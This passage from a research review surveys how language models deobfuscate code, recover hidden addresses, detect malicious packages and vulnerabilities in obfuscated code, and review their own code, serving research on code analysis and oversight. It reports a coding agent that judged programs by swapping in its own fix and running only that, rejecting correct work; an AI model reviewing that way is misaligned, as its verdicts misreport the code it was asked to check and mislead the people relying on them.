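The first column can mislead on its own because an obfuscated program already passes the tests, so a model could get a perfect score by returning it unchanged. JS-deobfuscator's S of 0.02 means it came close to doing this. GPT-4o's result is more impressive because it came first in both columns. The conventional tools failed almost entirely on one transformation, which makes a program stop working if anyone reformats it.

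Combining transformations made the task much harder. With six at once, only 20% of GPT-4o's rewrites ran correctly, and about 2% of the other models' did. With all seven, about 11% of GPT-4o's rewrites ran correctly, but only about 15% were valid JavaScript at all. Some of the invalid output in the benchmark came from models that repeated themselves or reached the output limit before finishing a long answer, which is weak evidence about whether they understood the code. Other errors came from misreading the code. For example, one program joined three pieces of input in a set order, and the model's rewrite joined them in a different order.

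Chen, Jin and Lin also tested 4,515 malicious scripts, checking whether each rewrite behaved like the original when run. GPT-4o succeeded on only 7.7%, largely because it refused many of the requests. Refusals explain only part of the drop, since the other five models averaged 16% on malware, compared with 56% on the puzzle solutions. The conventional tools did about as well on both. Many of the malicious scripts were already obfuscated when collected, so the models had more layers to remove.

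### Cleaning up compiled code

A lot of software is distributed only as a binary, a file of machine instructions made from the source code. Analysts usually run a binary through a decompiler, which reconstructs rough source code called pseudocode. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests how well models clean up pseudocode from obfuscated binaries. It starts with 2,092 short C and C++ programs and six transformations, and defines six levels of difficulty by how many transformations are combined.

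Pseudocode doesn't run, so the researchers couldn't check a rewrite by executing it. They scored its similarity to the pseudocode of the original program instead:

score = 0.55·E + 0.45·J

E is the similarity of the two versions, as measured by a small language model trained for this comparison. J is the number of inputs, global variables, function calls and return values that the versions share, divided by the number that appear in either. If E is 0.8 and the versions share three of four features, the score is 0.44 + 0.34 = 0.78. The score distinguished matching pairs of functions from non-matching ones with an AUROC of 0.93, so it is a good but not conclusive guide to whether two versions do the same thing.

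One study compared general models with two specialised ones, ChatDEOB and ReCopilot. ChatDEOB is fine-tuned on pairs of obfuscated and clean code, while ReCopilot is trained on other kinds of binary analysis. The general models included the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers.

| | One transformation | All six |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDEOB | 78.24% | 58.30% |
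| ReCopilot | 74.18% | 54.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.72% | 62.89% |

These percentages are similarity scores, not the share of programs that each model solved. With one transformation, the obfuscated pseudocode scores 71.65% before any model processes it. ChatDEOB improved that score by less than 7 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lowered it by 2 points. More than half of ChatDEOB's gain came from a single transformation, which splits simple assignments into several steps.

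DeepSeek-R1 did make the code much simpler. A standard estimate of the effort needed to read it fell by two-thirds, almost to the level of the original programs. A similarity score can't fully show whether its rewrites changed what the code did or were correct but written in a different style. Some general models, including GPT-4o, simplified the code so aggressively that they lost part of its meaning.

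ChatDEOB's score fell by 20 points when the number of transformations rose from one to six, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 7. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning, which they think helps a model work through combinations that it can't handle by matching familiar patterns. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly a hundred times larger than the other two models. ChatDEOB had an advantage on code with few transformations because the researchers rebuilt it on a newer base model and trained it on separate examples from the same collection of programs, so its training data closely resembled the test data.

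### Finding an encrypted address

A reader may need only one fact from a program, such as which computer it contacts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) put an internet address in each of 336 JavaScript programs and asked five models whether the code contained an address and, if so, what it was. Each program had 13 versions: one with the address in plain text, four that hid it by encoding or ordinary obfuscation, and eight that encrypted it.

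GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2 always found the address in the four unencrypted versions that hid it. The smaller Command-R7B did well on the simpler ones but never found it in the most heavily restructured one. When the address was encrypted, detection fell to about zero for all five models. Consistent with this, Claude 3 Sonnet reported an address in 38.5% of its answers, the same as the share of versions that were unencrypted (5 of 13).

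Morales and colleagues put both the key and the decryption routine in every encrypted program, so the models had all the information they needed but failed to use it.

How well this result measures understanding depends on the cipher. Half of the encrypted versions used AES, a strong modern cipher. Decrypting AES by hand takes a long series of exact calculations, and a human analyst would run the decryption routine instead. The models couldn't run code, and the fixed reply format left them no room to show their working. The other half used a much simpler cipher that needs only one small operation per character. A patient person could do that on paper, so failing on these versions is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models.

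The models rarely answered "don't know", though they were allowed to and it would have been sensible for a reader who saw that the program was decrypting something but couldn't work out what. GPT-4 Turbo did so 37 times and Claude 3 Sonnet 94 times, out of more than 4,300 questions each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2 never did. Gemini sometimes made up an address instead, nearly always the same one.

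Morales and colleagues conclude that current language models lack "true semantic reasoning", but their experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. They tested models mostly from 2024 and didn't let them reason in writing or use tools. Newer models with tools have since defeated much stronger obfuscation.

### Large programs that no model has seen

All the programs so far were fairly short, and many came from public collections that may have been in the models' training data. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tried to remove both advantages. Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 19 private programs that experts wrote from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines each. The experts also built 44 protection mechanisms, including encryption and ways to detect a debugger. Compiling the programs with different settings and protections gave 262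 binaries.

Each binary has six tasks that a computer can mark. For example, a model may have to decode files in a format that only the binary uses, or undo the effects of imitation malware without damaging the user's own data. The models worked as agents that could run the binaries and use professional analysis tools, so their scores don't depend only on how well they read code. The scores also depend on completing the task, because an agent that has worked out what the malware does gets no credit if its clean-up is incomplete.

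GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of the five models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) as of 1 September. In the runs that could be graded, it earned 61.4% of the points and fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. According to Vals AI, it fully solved 66% of the network-protocol binaries and 8% of the malware, but none of the 64 games, where the task was to find hidden features.

A revised version of the paper adds newer models, and GPT-6 Astra does far better. The last column below counts every binary without a gradable result as unsolved:

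| | Binaries graded | Points earned | Fully solved, of those graded | Fully solved, of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 43.0% | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

GPT-6 Astra has so few graded results mainly because it often refused on safety grounds. It has none for games or firmware (the software built into devices), so its 82.3% leaves out the games that GPT-5.6 Sol never fully solved. Spence and colleagues also report an internal evaluation with the cybersecurity safeguards off and no limit on spending, in which GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the binaries on an average attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. Its refusals in the public test were therefore not due to a lack of ability. An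 analyst with four conflicting answers would still have to work out which one was right, and the researchers did not test whether a model could do that.

SRE-Bench also separates the difficulty of the programs from the difficulty of the obfuscation by comparing protected and unprotected binaries that are otherwise built the same way. Protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of 6 to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each point cost about one and a half times as much on protected binaries. A model's score on unprotected binaries is thus a poor guide to how it will do on protected ones.

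On smaller programs, the best agents now do about as well as people. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares nine agents with human reverse engineers on two compact challenges. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the top human result or beat it on both challenges. The other six were much less consistent. The strong agents kept fetching new parts of the program, while people went back over parts they had already inspected.

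A model can't always read a whole program at once. In a sample of 4,000 real binaries, *Humans vs. Machines* found that the decompiled code was too long for a window of a million tokens (the units of text that models read) in 1.9% to 39.1% of cases, depending on the type of binary. An agent then has to choose which parts to read, and it could miss the important part even if it understands everything it reads.

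### Reliance on names and familiar code

The models may fail because they rely on clues like meaningful names and familiar patterns instead of working out what each line does. Fang and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. GPT-4 recognised test code from a variable called "Benchmark", and identified a file as part of a Twitter project although the file never mentioned Twitter. It also claimed that one program used a popular data-analysis library. The program never loaded that library, but it did load two others that often appear with it.

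Anecdotes like these show that a model uses names, but not how much its understanding depends on them. An experiment can measure this by changing only the names. Suppose somebody renames the price function `apply_discount`. It still returns 35 for three items at 10 each, but a reader who trusts the name will expect less than 30.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, ran this kind of experiment with 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. They asked models to predict each function's output, and compared the results with those of 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two strongest models and the students:

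| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 |

Removing the meaning from names barely lowered either model's score, but misleading names lowered each score by 10 to 12 points. The logic was the same in both cases, so the names must have caused the difference. These models seem able to trace a short function without helpful names, but wrong names still mislead them. The students as a group lost only 2 or 3 points. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, perhaps because they stopped relying on names and followed the code. No model improved in this way. However, the comparison is uncertain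 because only some of the 50 students were in the experienced group.

The effect on the models also depended on the language. Misleading names lowered the larger model's accuracy from 58% to 38% in JavaScript, but only from 70% to 65% in Python. With ten functions in each language, it is hard to tell whether the language or the particular functions caused the difference.

Le and colleagues expected misleading names to make models confidently wrong, as they can with people, but the evidence was mixed. On a separate set of 50 problems, misleading names raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers on 24 problems and lowered it on 26, compared with meaningless names.

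Flattening the control flow also lowered both models' accuracy by about 7 points, even though it left the names intact. Accuracy tended to be lower when the flattened code had more states to keep track of, although the correlation was weak (about −0.2 in Python). These errors look more like losing track of a long calculation than being misled by names. The models that reason step by step also tended to do worse on the problems the students found hard, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while for the other models the correlation was close to zero.

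The models in that experiment were tiny by current standards, with no more than 8 billion parameters. In SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues tested larger models on unprotected binaries, both with the names of functions and variables intact and with those names stripped out. Stripping the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's barely changed.

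This result probably differs from the finding that meaningless names did no harm because the program is much longer. A model can follow every step of a fifteen-line function, but in a program of 17,000 lines it needs names to find the relevant code. Stripping may also make the analysis tools less useful, because they can use the same information to find where each function begins. The lost points therefore don't measure only how much the models themselves rely on names.

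Spence and colleagues also tested whether models do better on familiar code. They gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same file-decoding task with three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways. The first was new but small, at about 1,100 lines. The second was a well-known public program with around 200 lines changed, and the third was one of the large private programs from the benchmark. Both models solved all eight versions of the first two programs. On the private program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions, at about 14 times the cost of the altered public one, and GPT-5.5 solved three. This suggests that recognising a program can replace much of the work of analysing it. But the private program may also have been harder in other ways, and the test used only one program of each kind.

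The evidence that models rely on names is therefore strongest for small or weaker models, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that better models can overcome this reliance, at least when names are missing. The effect of false clues is harder to assess. SRE-Bench's protections, which barely affected GPT-6 Astra's performance, combine deceptive text with many other techniques, so the separate effect of the deceptive text is unknown.

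## Judging whether obfuscated code is malicious or vulnerable

To judge a program, a reviewer has to know what it is for as well as what it does. Code that reads private files and sends them to another computer could be backing them up or stealing them. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song et al., 2026) analysed 7,889 explanations that security experts gave for calling code malicious. In 58% of them, the main argument was that the code did not fit the purpose of the software, as when a charting library lets a stranger control the computer. Another 23% were mainly about the setting in which the code ran, such as an installation script that downloads another program. A model therefore also needs to know what similar software normally does, which the code itself may not show.

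Malicious code does harm on purpose, whereas a vulnerability is usually a mistake that an attacker could exploit. A reviewer looks for malice by asking what the code is for, and for vulnerabilities by imagining inputs that the programmer did not expect. Success at one task is only weak evidence of success at the other.

### Concealment as a clue and as a distraction

Heavy obfuscation is some evidence of malice, but a model that gives it too much weight will flag harmless software. A model will also miss harmful code if it can't follow what the code does.

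Guo and colleagues found that two models made opposite errors on the same obfuscated packages. They ran 1,041 malicious and 1,019 benign Python packages through a standard obfuscator, which renames variables, flattens the control flow and encodes text. Since both groups were obfuscated the same way, obfuscation gave no indication of which packages were malicious. When asked for a verdict with no other help, GPT-4o-mini missed 84.86% of the malicious packages, although it had been about 97% accurate on readable ones. GPT-4o flagged 62.12% of the benign packages. Its false alarms would do less damage in practice, because most benign packages are not obfuscated this heavily.

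*CASHEWS* (2026), which presents a tool that prepares packages for review by language models, gives real examples of both problems. A model flagged one harmless package just because it contained a block of encoded code. Earlier research cited in the paper found that an obfuscated line that only prints "Hello, World!" consistently caused false alarms. The paper also describes how attackers compromised a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads in June 2026 and put the malicious code in a 4.5 MB file, far more than many models can read at once. A detector that skips very large files would never examine it.

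A model can only use concealment as a clue if it notices it, and the evidence that models do is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) found that models could recognise obfuscated apps and name the techniques without special training. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested whether models could identify specific warning signs. When models reported that a package hid something by encoding it, they were right 89% of the time on average, but they caught only 30% of such cases, and the best model caught 39%. The results may differ because an obfuscator often changes an app throughout, whereas a package may contain only one encoded string among thousands of ordinary lines.

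### When obfuscation helps a model find a vulnerability

In December 2025, Li and colleagues tested how each of three classes of obfuscation (layout, data and control-flow changes) affects the search for vulnerabilities. They collected 565 files with known vulnerabilities: 128 in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), 143 in C, 84 in C++ and 210 in Python. GPT-4o rewrote each file in 12 ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand and corrected the errors they found. Some errors probably remained in the almost 6,800 rewritten files.

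Fifteen models then looked for vulnerabilities in the original and obfuscated files. They ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025. A model succeeded only if its report named the right type of vulnerability. The next table averages over all models and all 12 rewrites, and every column is a share of all cases:

| | Found in the original | Found in the original but missed after obfuscation | Missed in the original but found after obfuscation |
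|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% |

The totals changed by only 1 to 3 points after obfuscation. But in C, the models missed more than half of the vulnerabilities they had found before, and made up for most of the loss by finding others. A stable total therefore doesn't mean that a model will still find a particular vulnerability once the code is obfuscated.

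DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, shows how little the broad class of obfuscation mattered on average. These are its percentages of correct reports:

| | Original | Layout | Data | Control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 83 | 81 | 81 | 78 |
| Python | 24 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| C | 17 | 18 | 19 | 13 |

Changes to control flow worsened the results most in all three languages, while layout and data changes slightly improved them in Python and C. The effects varied much more between individual techniques within a class than between classes.

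Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation can help a model find a vulnerability, even though it makes code harder to read, because it can remove misleading clues. For example, a reviewer who trusts the name `check_permission` may not notice that the check is missing. Comments can also mislead, and DeepSeek-V3's score on the Python files rose from 24% to 29% after GPT-4o deleted the comments.

Another explanation is that obfuscated code makes models report more problems of every kind. On the C files, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reported some vulnerability in 39% of the originals and 80% of the versions with meaningless names. It named the right type in only 8% of the originals and 17% of the renamed files. A report counts as a success even if it lists several wrong vulnerabilities along with the right one, so a model can improve its score by listing more. Every file in the test was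 vulnerable, so there is no false-alarm rate to show how much of the improvement came from models listing more vulnerabilities.

Some of the changes may also have nothing to do with obfuscation. A model that is nearly undecided about a file could change its answer after any rewrite, even one that makes the code clearer. The experiment had no such rewrites for comparison. This matters most for the difficult C and Python files, where the models were usually wrong before obfuscation.

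Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex. The agents mostly did better than the plain models, both before and after obfuscation. However, the comparison used only 40 files, which the researchers picked because the plain models' results changed most on them, so the plain models were bound to look unstable. When the researchers ran Copilot with DeepSeek-V3, it identified one Python file as obfuscated but did not report the vulnerability. DeepSeek-V3 on its own and Copilot with GPT-5 had both found the vulnerability in that file.

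### More false alarms on compiler-obfuscated code

In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) also included safe code, so their results can show false alarms. They used a standard tool to obfuscate 20 vulnerable and 20 safe C functions during compilation. The models read the code in the compiler's intermediate language, a form between C and machine instructions. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged every function three times, each time in a new conversation, and Böke and Torka used the majority verdict.

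| | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Obfuscation barely lowered ChatGPT-4o's hit rate and raised Gemini's and Claude's, but all three models flagged most of the safe functions. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 35 points to 15 for Gemini, from 30 to 20 for Claude and from 60 to 5 for ChatGPT-4o, which could then hardly tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. Böke and Torka warn that obfuscation makes models pass vulnerable functions as safe, but their figures mostly show the opposite.

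They also report F1, a common score that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 · precision · hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

F1 is high only if precision and hit rate are both high, but it ignores the harmless items that a detector correctly passes. Claude's F1 rose from 0.666 to 0.692 after obfuscation, even though its false alarms increased from 8 to 14. A detector that flagged all 40 functions would have an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, hit rate 1), which is close to both of Claude's scores.

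With 20 functions of each kind, a single changed verdict moves a rate by 5 points, so the differences between the models may be due to chance. The increase in false alarms is more convincing because it is large and appears in all three models. Its cause is less clear, because the prompt for the altered functions called them "obfuscated", which may itself have made the models more suspicious. The paper's title mentions malware detection, but the functions contained vulnerabilities, so the results do not show how well these models recognise malware.

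### Comparing a package with known malware

Research on malware often uses packages from npm and from PyPI, its counterpart for Python code. Anyone can publish a package there, and a programmer who installs it may run its code immediately. Guo, Song and colleagues built a detector called IntelGuard that gives a language model some of the background that human analysts have. They collected 8,024 web pages from security companies and other sources, and kept 4,420 with a detailed analysis of malicious code. IntelGuard then examines a new package in five steps:

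1. It finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that open files, contact the internet or run commands.
2. It traces each call backwards to collect the code that leads to it.
3. A language model describes what this code does.
4. IntelGuard retrieves similar examples of known malware, together with the experts' reasons for calling them malicious.
5. GPT-4.1-mini compares the new code with these examples and gives a verdict. One malicious piece is enough to flag the whole package.

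Step 4 gives equal weight to how the code is written and what it does:

similarity = 0.5 · code similarity + 0.5 · behaviour similarity

In one example, obfuscated code scored only 0.42 for code similarity to a known attack but 0.93 for behaviour similarity, giving a combined score of 0.675. Renaming every variable changes the code a great deal but barely changes the description of its behaviour.

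Guo and colleagues tested IntelGuard on ordinary PyPI packages and on the obfuscated set that had misled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They also tested SocketAI, an earlier method in which a model reviews its own findings over three rounds. Some of these rates follow from the published precision and accuracy:

| | Hit rate, ordinary | Hit rate, obfuscated | False-alarm rate, ordinary | False-alarm rate, obfuscated |
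|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 98.5% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| SocketAI | 87.1% | 87.4% | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 96.1% | 15.1% | 2.1% | 8.7% |

On obfuscated packages, IntelGuard's accuracy fell from 99% to 96.5%, but its false-alarm rate became almost nine times as high. If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, about 16% of the ordinary packages it flagged would be malicious, compared with 2% of the obfuscated ones. SocketAI detected the same share of malware with obfuscation as without it, but raised about three times as many false alarms. Similarly, in Böke and Torka's study, obfuscation mainly led models to flag safe code.

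Guo and colleagues attribute IntelGuard's large improvement over GPT-4o-mini to the retrieved knowledge. Some of the improvement may come from the language model, because IntelGuard uses the newer GPT-4.1-mini. SocketAI is a closer comparison, since it uses GPT-4.1-mini and a smaller model from the same generation. It still did much worse than IntelGuard, though the two methods also differ in how they select and present the code.

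The background knowledge matters even when the code is easy to read. One package's name imitated AngularJS, a popular tool for building websites, and its code made a web request that sent no sensitive data. GPT-4o-mini called the package benign, which is reasonable from the code alone. IntelGuard flagged the package because IntelGuard's collection linked the address it contacted to earlier packages with imitation names.

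*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a similar result for another detector, PyGuard. PyGuard uses a language model to turn code into a sequence of simple actions, such as "create directory" or "send HTTP request". It then compares the sequence with 304 patterns taken from malicious packages and from benign packages that older tools often flagged by mistake. It was 98.28% accurate on 2,069 packages altered by the same obfuscator used to test IntelGuard. However, when experts checked 500 pieces of code, they found that 4.8% of the extracted actions did not exist in the code.

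### Why some detectors age better than others

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 npm detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign packages. IntelGuard came first with an F1 of 95.98%, a precision of 98.24% and a hit rate of 93.82%. Wenbo Guo, who led the comparison, is also the first author of the IntelGuard and PyGuard papers. This overlap is a reason for some caution, but the researchers have released the test packages and the evaluation framework.

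GuardDog, a free tool that uses fixed rules and no language model, came second with an F1 of 93.32%. SocketAI ran on GPT-4.1-mini, as IntelGuard did, but scored 61.16% because it missed more than half of the malware. The researchers attribute this to how SocketAI uses the model. Its prompts tell the model to challenge its initial findings, which often leads it to withdraw correct ones, and SocketAI reads no more than 20 files per package. The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial version may do better.

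These scores are weak evidence of how well detectors handle obfuscation because 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection. The researchers sorted the remaining packages by eight evasion techniques, some of which were forms of obfuscation. IntelGuard's hit rate averaged 81.3% across these techniques. Packages that combined four or more techniques were caught by more detectors than packages with fewer, because that much concealment is itself conspicuous.

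Guo and colleagues compared how well the detectors caught malware from different years, with most of the malicious packages dating from 2021 to 2025. One version of SAP, a conventional detector that learns from statistics about a package's text and files, caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. ProfMal, which learns from graphs of a program's behaviour, fell from 90% to 66% over the same period. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards.

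The malware had become simpler, although researchers usually attribute such declines to attackers becoming more sophisticated. The average number of calls to sensitive functions fell from 12.5 per package in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023, and encoded text became less common. SAP had learned to treat encoded text as a warning sign, so it missed malware that looked like ordinary code. Guo and colleagues conclude that a detector stays effective longer if it looks for what malware has to do, such as steal data, than if it looks for how malware tends to be written, which attackers can easily change.

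The same argument applies to obfuscation, which changes how code is written but not what it does. IntelGuard's small loss of accuracy on obfuscated packages fits this explanation, but other results from the comparison complicate it. GENIE also looks for what malware achieves, by tracking whether private data reaches the internet, yet its hit rate varied between 4% and 72% across periods. Its definition of theft was so narrow that many real thefts did not meet it. Packj's static version, which looks for sensitive functions, caught over 97% of the malware in every period, but it also flagged about 85% of the benign packages. A detector that flags nearly everything will keep a high hit rate even when malware changes. IntelGuard may also have benefited from a collection of reports that covers attacks from the same years.

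### Judging code that the same model obfuscated

Most of these results do not show whether a model can judge its own obfuscated code. Standard tools produced the obfuscation in the compiler experiment and in the tests of IntelGuard and PyGuard, while the npm comparison used malicious packages as attackers had published them. The experiment by Li and colleagues is the exception, because GPT-4o rewrote all the files and was also one of the 15 models that searched them for vulnerabilities. If writing obfuscated code helps a model judge it, GPT-4o's performance should have dropped less than that of the other models.

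The following table compares GPT-4o with two models that had no part in the rewriting. It gives the percentages of vulnerabilities they identified, averaged over the 12 rewrites:

| | C, original | C, obfuscated | Python, original | Python, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 9 | 27 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 15 |

GPT-4o lost 7 points in C and 6 in Python, more than either of the other models. Its loss in C was not unusual, since DeepSeek-R1 lost about 5 points there. GPT-4o showed no advantage on code it had obfuscated itself. Its larger losses don't prove that it had a disadvantage, because it started with the highest score in Python, so its score had more room to fall.

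This is also an incomplete test of the generation-detection gap. The researchers had corrected GPT-4o's mistakes, so some of the code was not entirely its own. They scored whether it found the vulnerability, but not whether it noticed the obfuscation, and they used no safe files. GPT-4o is also an old model. The much newer GPT-6 Astra, which still understood heavily protected programs, might judge its own obfuscated code far better. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the code less readable while keeping it working, but did not mention the vulnerability. A model that tried to hide a vulnerability might produce code that is harder to judge.

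## When a model reviews its own code or another model's

GPT-4o had no visible advantage in judging code that it had obfuscated itself, but Li and colleagues did not set out to compare writing with reviewing. The studies that do compare them mostly use ordinary model-written code, whose flaws are accidental and undisguised. Researchers can use such code to test whether writing a program makes a model a better or worse judge of it, and what changes when another model reviews it, but not whether a model can detect what its own obfuscation hides.

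### Reviewing code with proven flaws

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) came closest to a direct comparison. Five models each wrote programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks, 250 in all. An analysis tool called COBALT then proved that 90 of the programs were vulnerable by finding numbers that would trigger a flaw. In a typical case, a program multiplies the number of items by the size of each one to work out how much memory to reserve. If the number of items is huge, the product is too large for the computer to store and wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory for its data.

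Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. (The remaining review timed out.) The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, or 78.7%:

| | Flawed programs identified | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 68% |
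| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 67% |

Blain and Noiseux conclude that models know about these flaws but do not apply that knowledge when writing code. If so, the models review code better than they write it, which is the opposite of the suspected gap between generation and detection.

The comparison favors reviewing, because every program in the review test was one that the model had got wrong. Writing therefore scored zero on this set by design, and reviewing could only do better. Blain and Noiseux also compare the 78.7% with 55.8%, the share of programs with a vulnerability in their main experiment. But that experiment used a larger set of 500 tasks and a partly different group of models. On the 50 tasks, the share was 64.8%.

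A bigger problem is that the models reviewed only flawed code. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its flawed programs, but it would also have done so by calling every program vulnerable. This is a serious possibility because when Blain and Noiseux told the models to write secure code on the same 50 tasks, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. If the models knew about the flaws and merely needed a reminder, the reminder should have helped more. The 78.7% could mean that a reminder works better once there is finished code to examine, or that the models call most code vulnerable when someone asks for a security review.

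The sample is also small. With 17 to 19 programs per model, one changed verdict moves a hit rate by 5 or 6 points, so the ranking in the table means little. Blain and Noiseux used COBALT, which is made by the company they founded, to determine which programs counted as flawed, although they confirmed six of seven sample flaws by running the code.

The coding agent tested in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) rejected all 157 buggy programs in its test set, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, which its hit rate alone doesn't show. The session logs help explain these false rejections. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews and rejected the program in all 171. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

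### Verdicts on subtler mistakes

In May, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) ran a second same-model test, *Articulate but Wrong*, with mistakes that do not make a program crash. They asked 11 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to convert short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so a careless conversion runs without error but returns different numbers. On the 20 functions with traps of this kind, 262 of 660 conversions changed the function's behaviour.

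Each model then saw the original function next to its own conversion, without being told who had written it, and judged whether the two behaved the same. Having both versions, as with the price function, makes a reviewer's job unusually easy. The models still approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions, so on average they caught about 68%.

Hardly any model was close to that average. Six caught all of their own faulty conversions, while the other five missed between 21% and 100% of theirs. The model that missed all of its own sometimes explained correctly that the two languages divide differently, but then concluded that the behaviour had not changed. It stated the rule without applying it to the two lines of code it was reviewing, much like the models that defined concepts they could not use.

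The six perfect scores warrant the same caution as Mistral Large's. Reddy and colleagues collected verdicts on nearly all of their 1,980 conversions, including the correct ones, but they report the models' accuracy only on the faulty ones.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, did measure false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python code for steps in scientific problems, and tests written by scientists sorted the results into 81 defective programs and 150 correct ones. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, then read each program eight times. A program counted as flagged if any of the eight readings found a problem serious enough to block it:

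| | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, on its own code | 25.9% | 18.0% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.8% | 36.0% | 36.8 points |

Haiku 4.5 could barely tell its defective programs from its correct ones. When the task description presented the whole scientific problem and not just the step, it flagged 40.8% of the defective programs and 27.3% of the correct ones, still a difference of only 13.5 percentage points. These results make a hit rate of 78.7% weaker evidence that models can generally recognise their own mistakes.

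These results don't show that Haiku 4.5 did badly because the code was its own. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and GPT-5.6 Terra may be a better reviewer. The comparison was also uneven, because Dong's system ran Haiku 4.5 at a setting that makes it give nearly the same answer each time. Its eight readings were therefore little better than one, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra's readings varied and each could find something new. Some of the scientists' tests also reject correct solutions, so a few of the programs counted as defective may have been fine.

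Dong's results on general-purpose code depend heavily on the reviewer's threshold for flagging a program. Haiku 4.5 had written 110 programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company, blocked 4 of these and 5 of 150 correct programs. If any reported problem counts as a flag, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 59% of the flawed programs and 34% of the correct ones. It often reported problems that it didn't consider serious enough to block the code.

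Some of the misses were also reasonable. Reviewers from the first three models tested all missed the same 57 of the 110 flawed programs. Two models acting as raters agreed that in 44 of these cases the task description did not settle what the program should do. Reviewing such a program is like reading the price function without knowing that the shop promised free delivery.

### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

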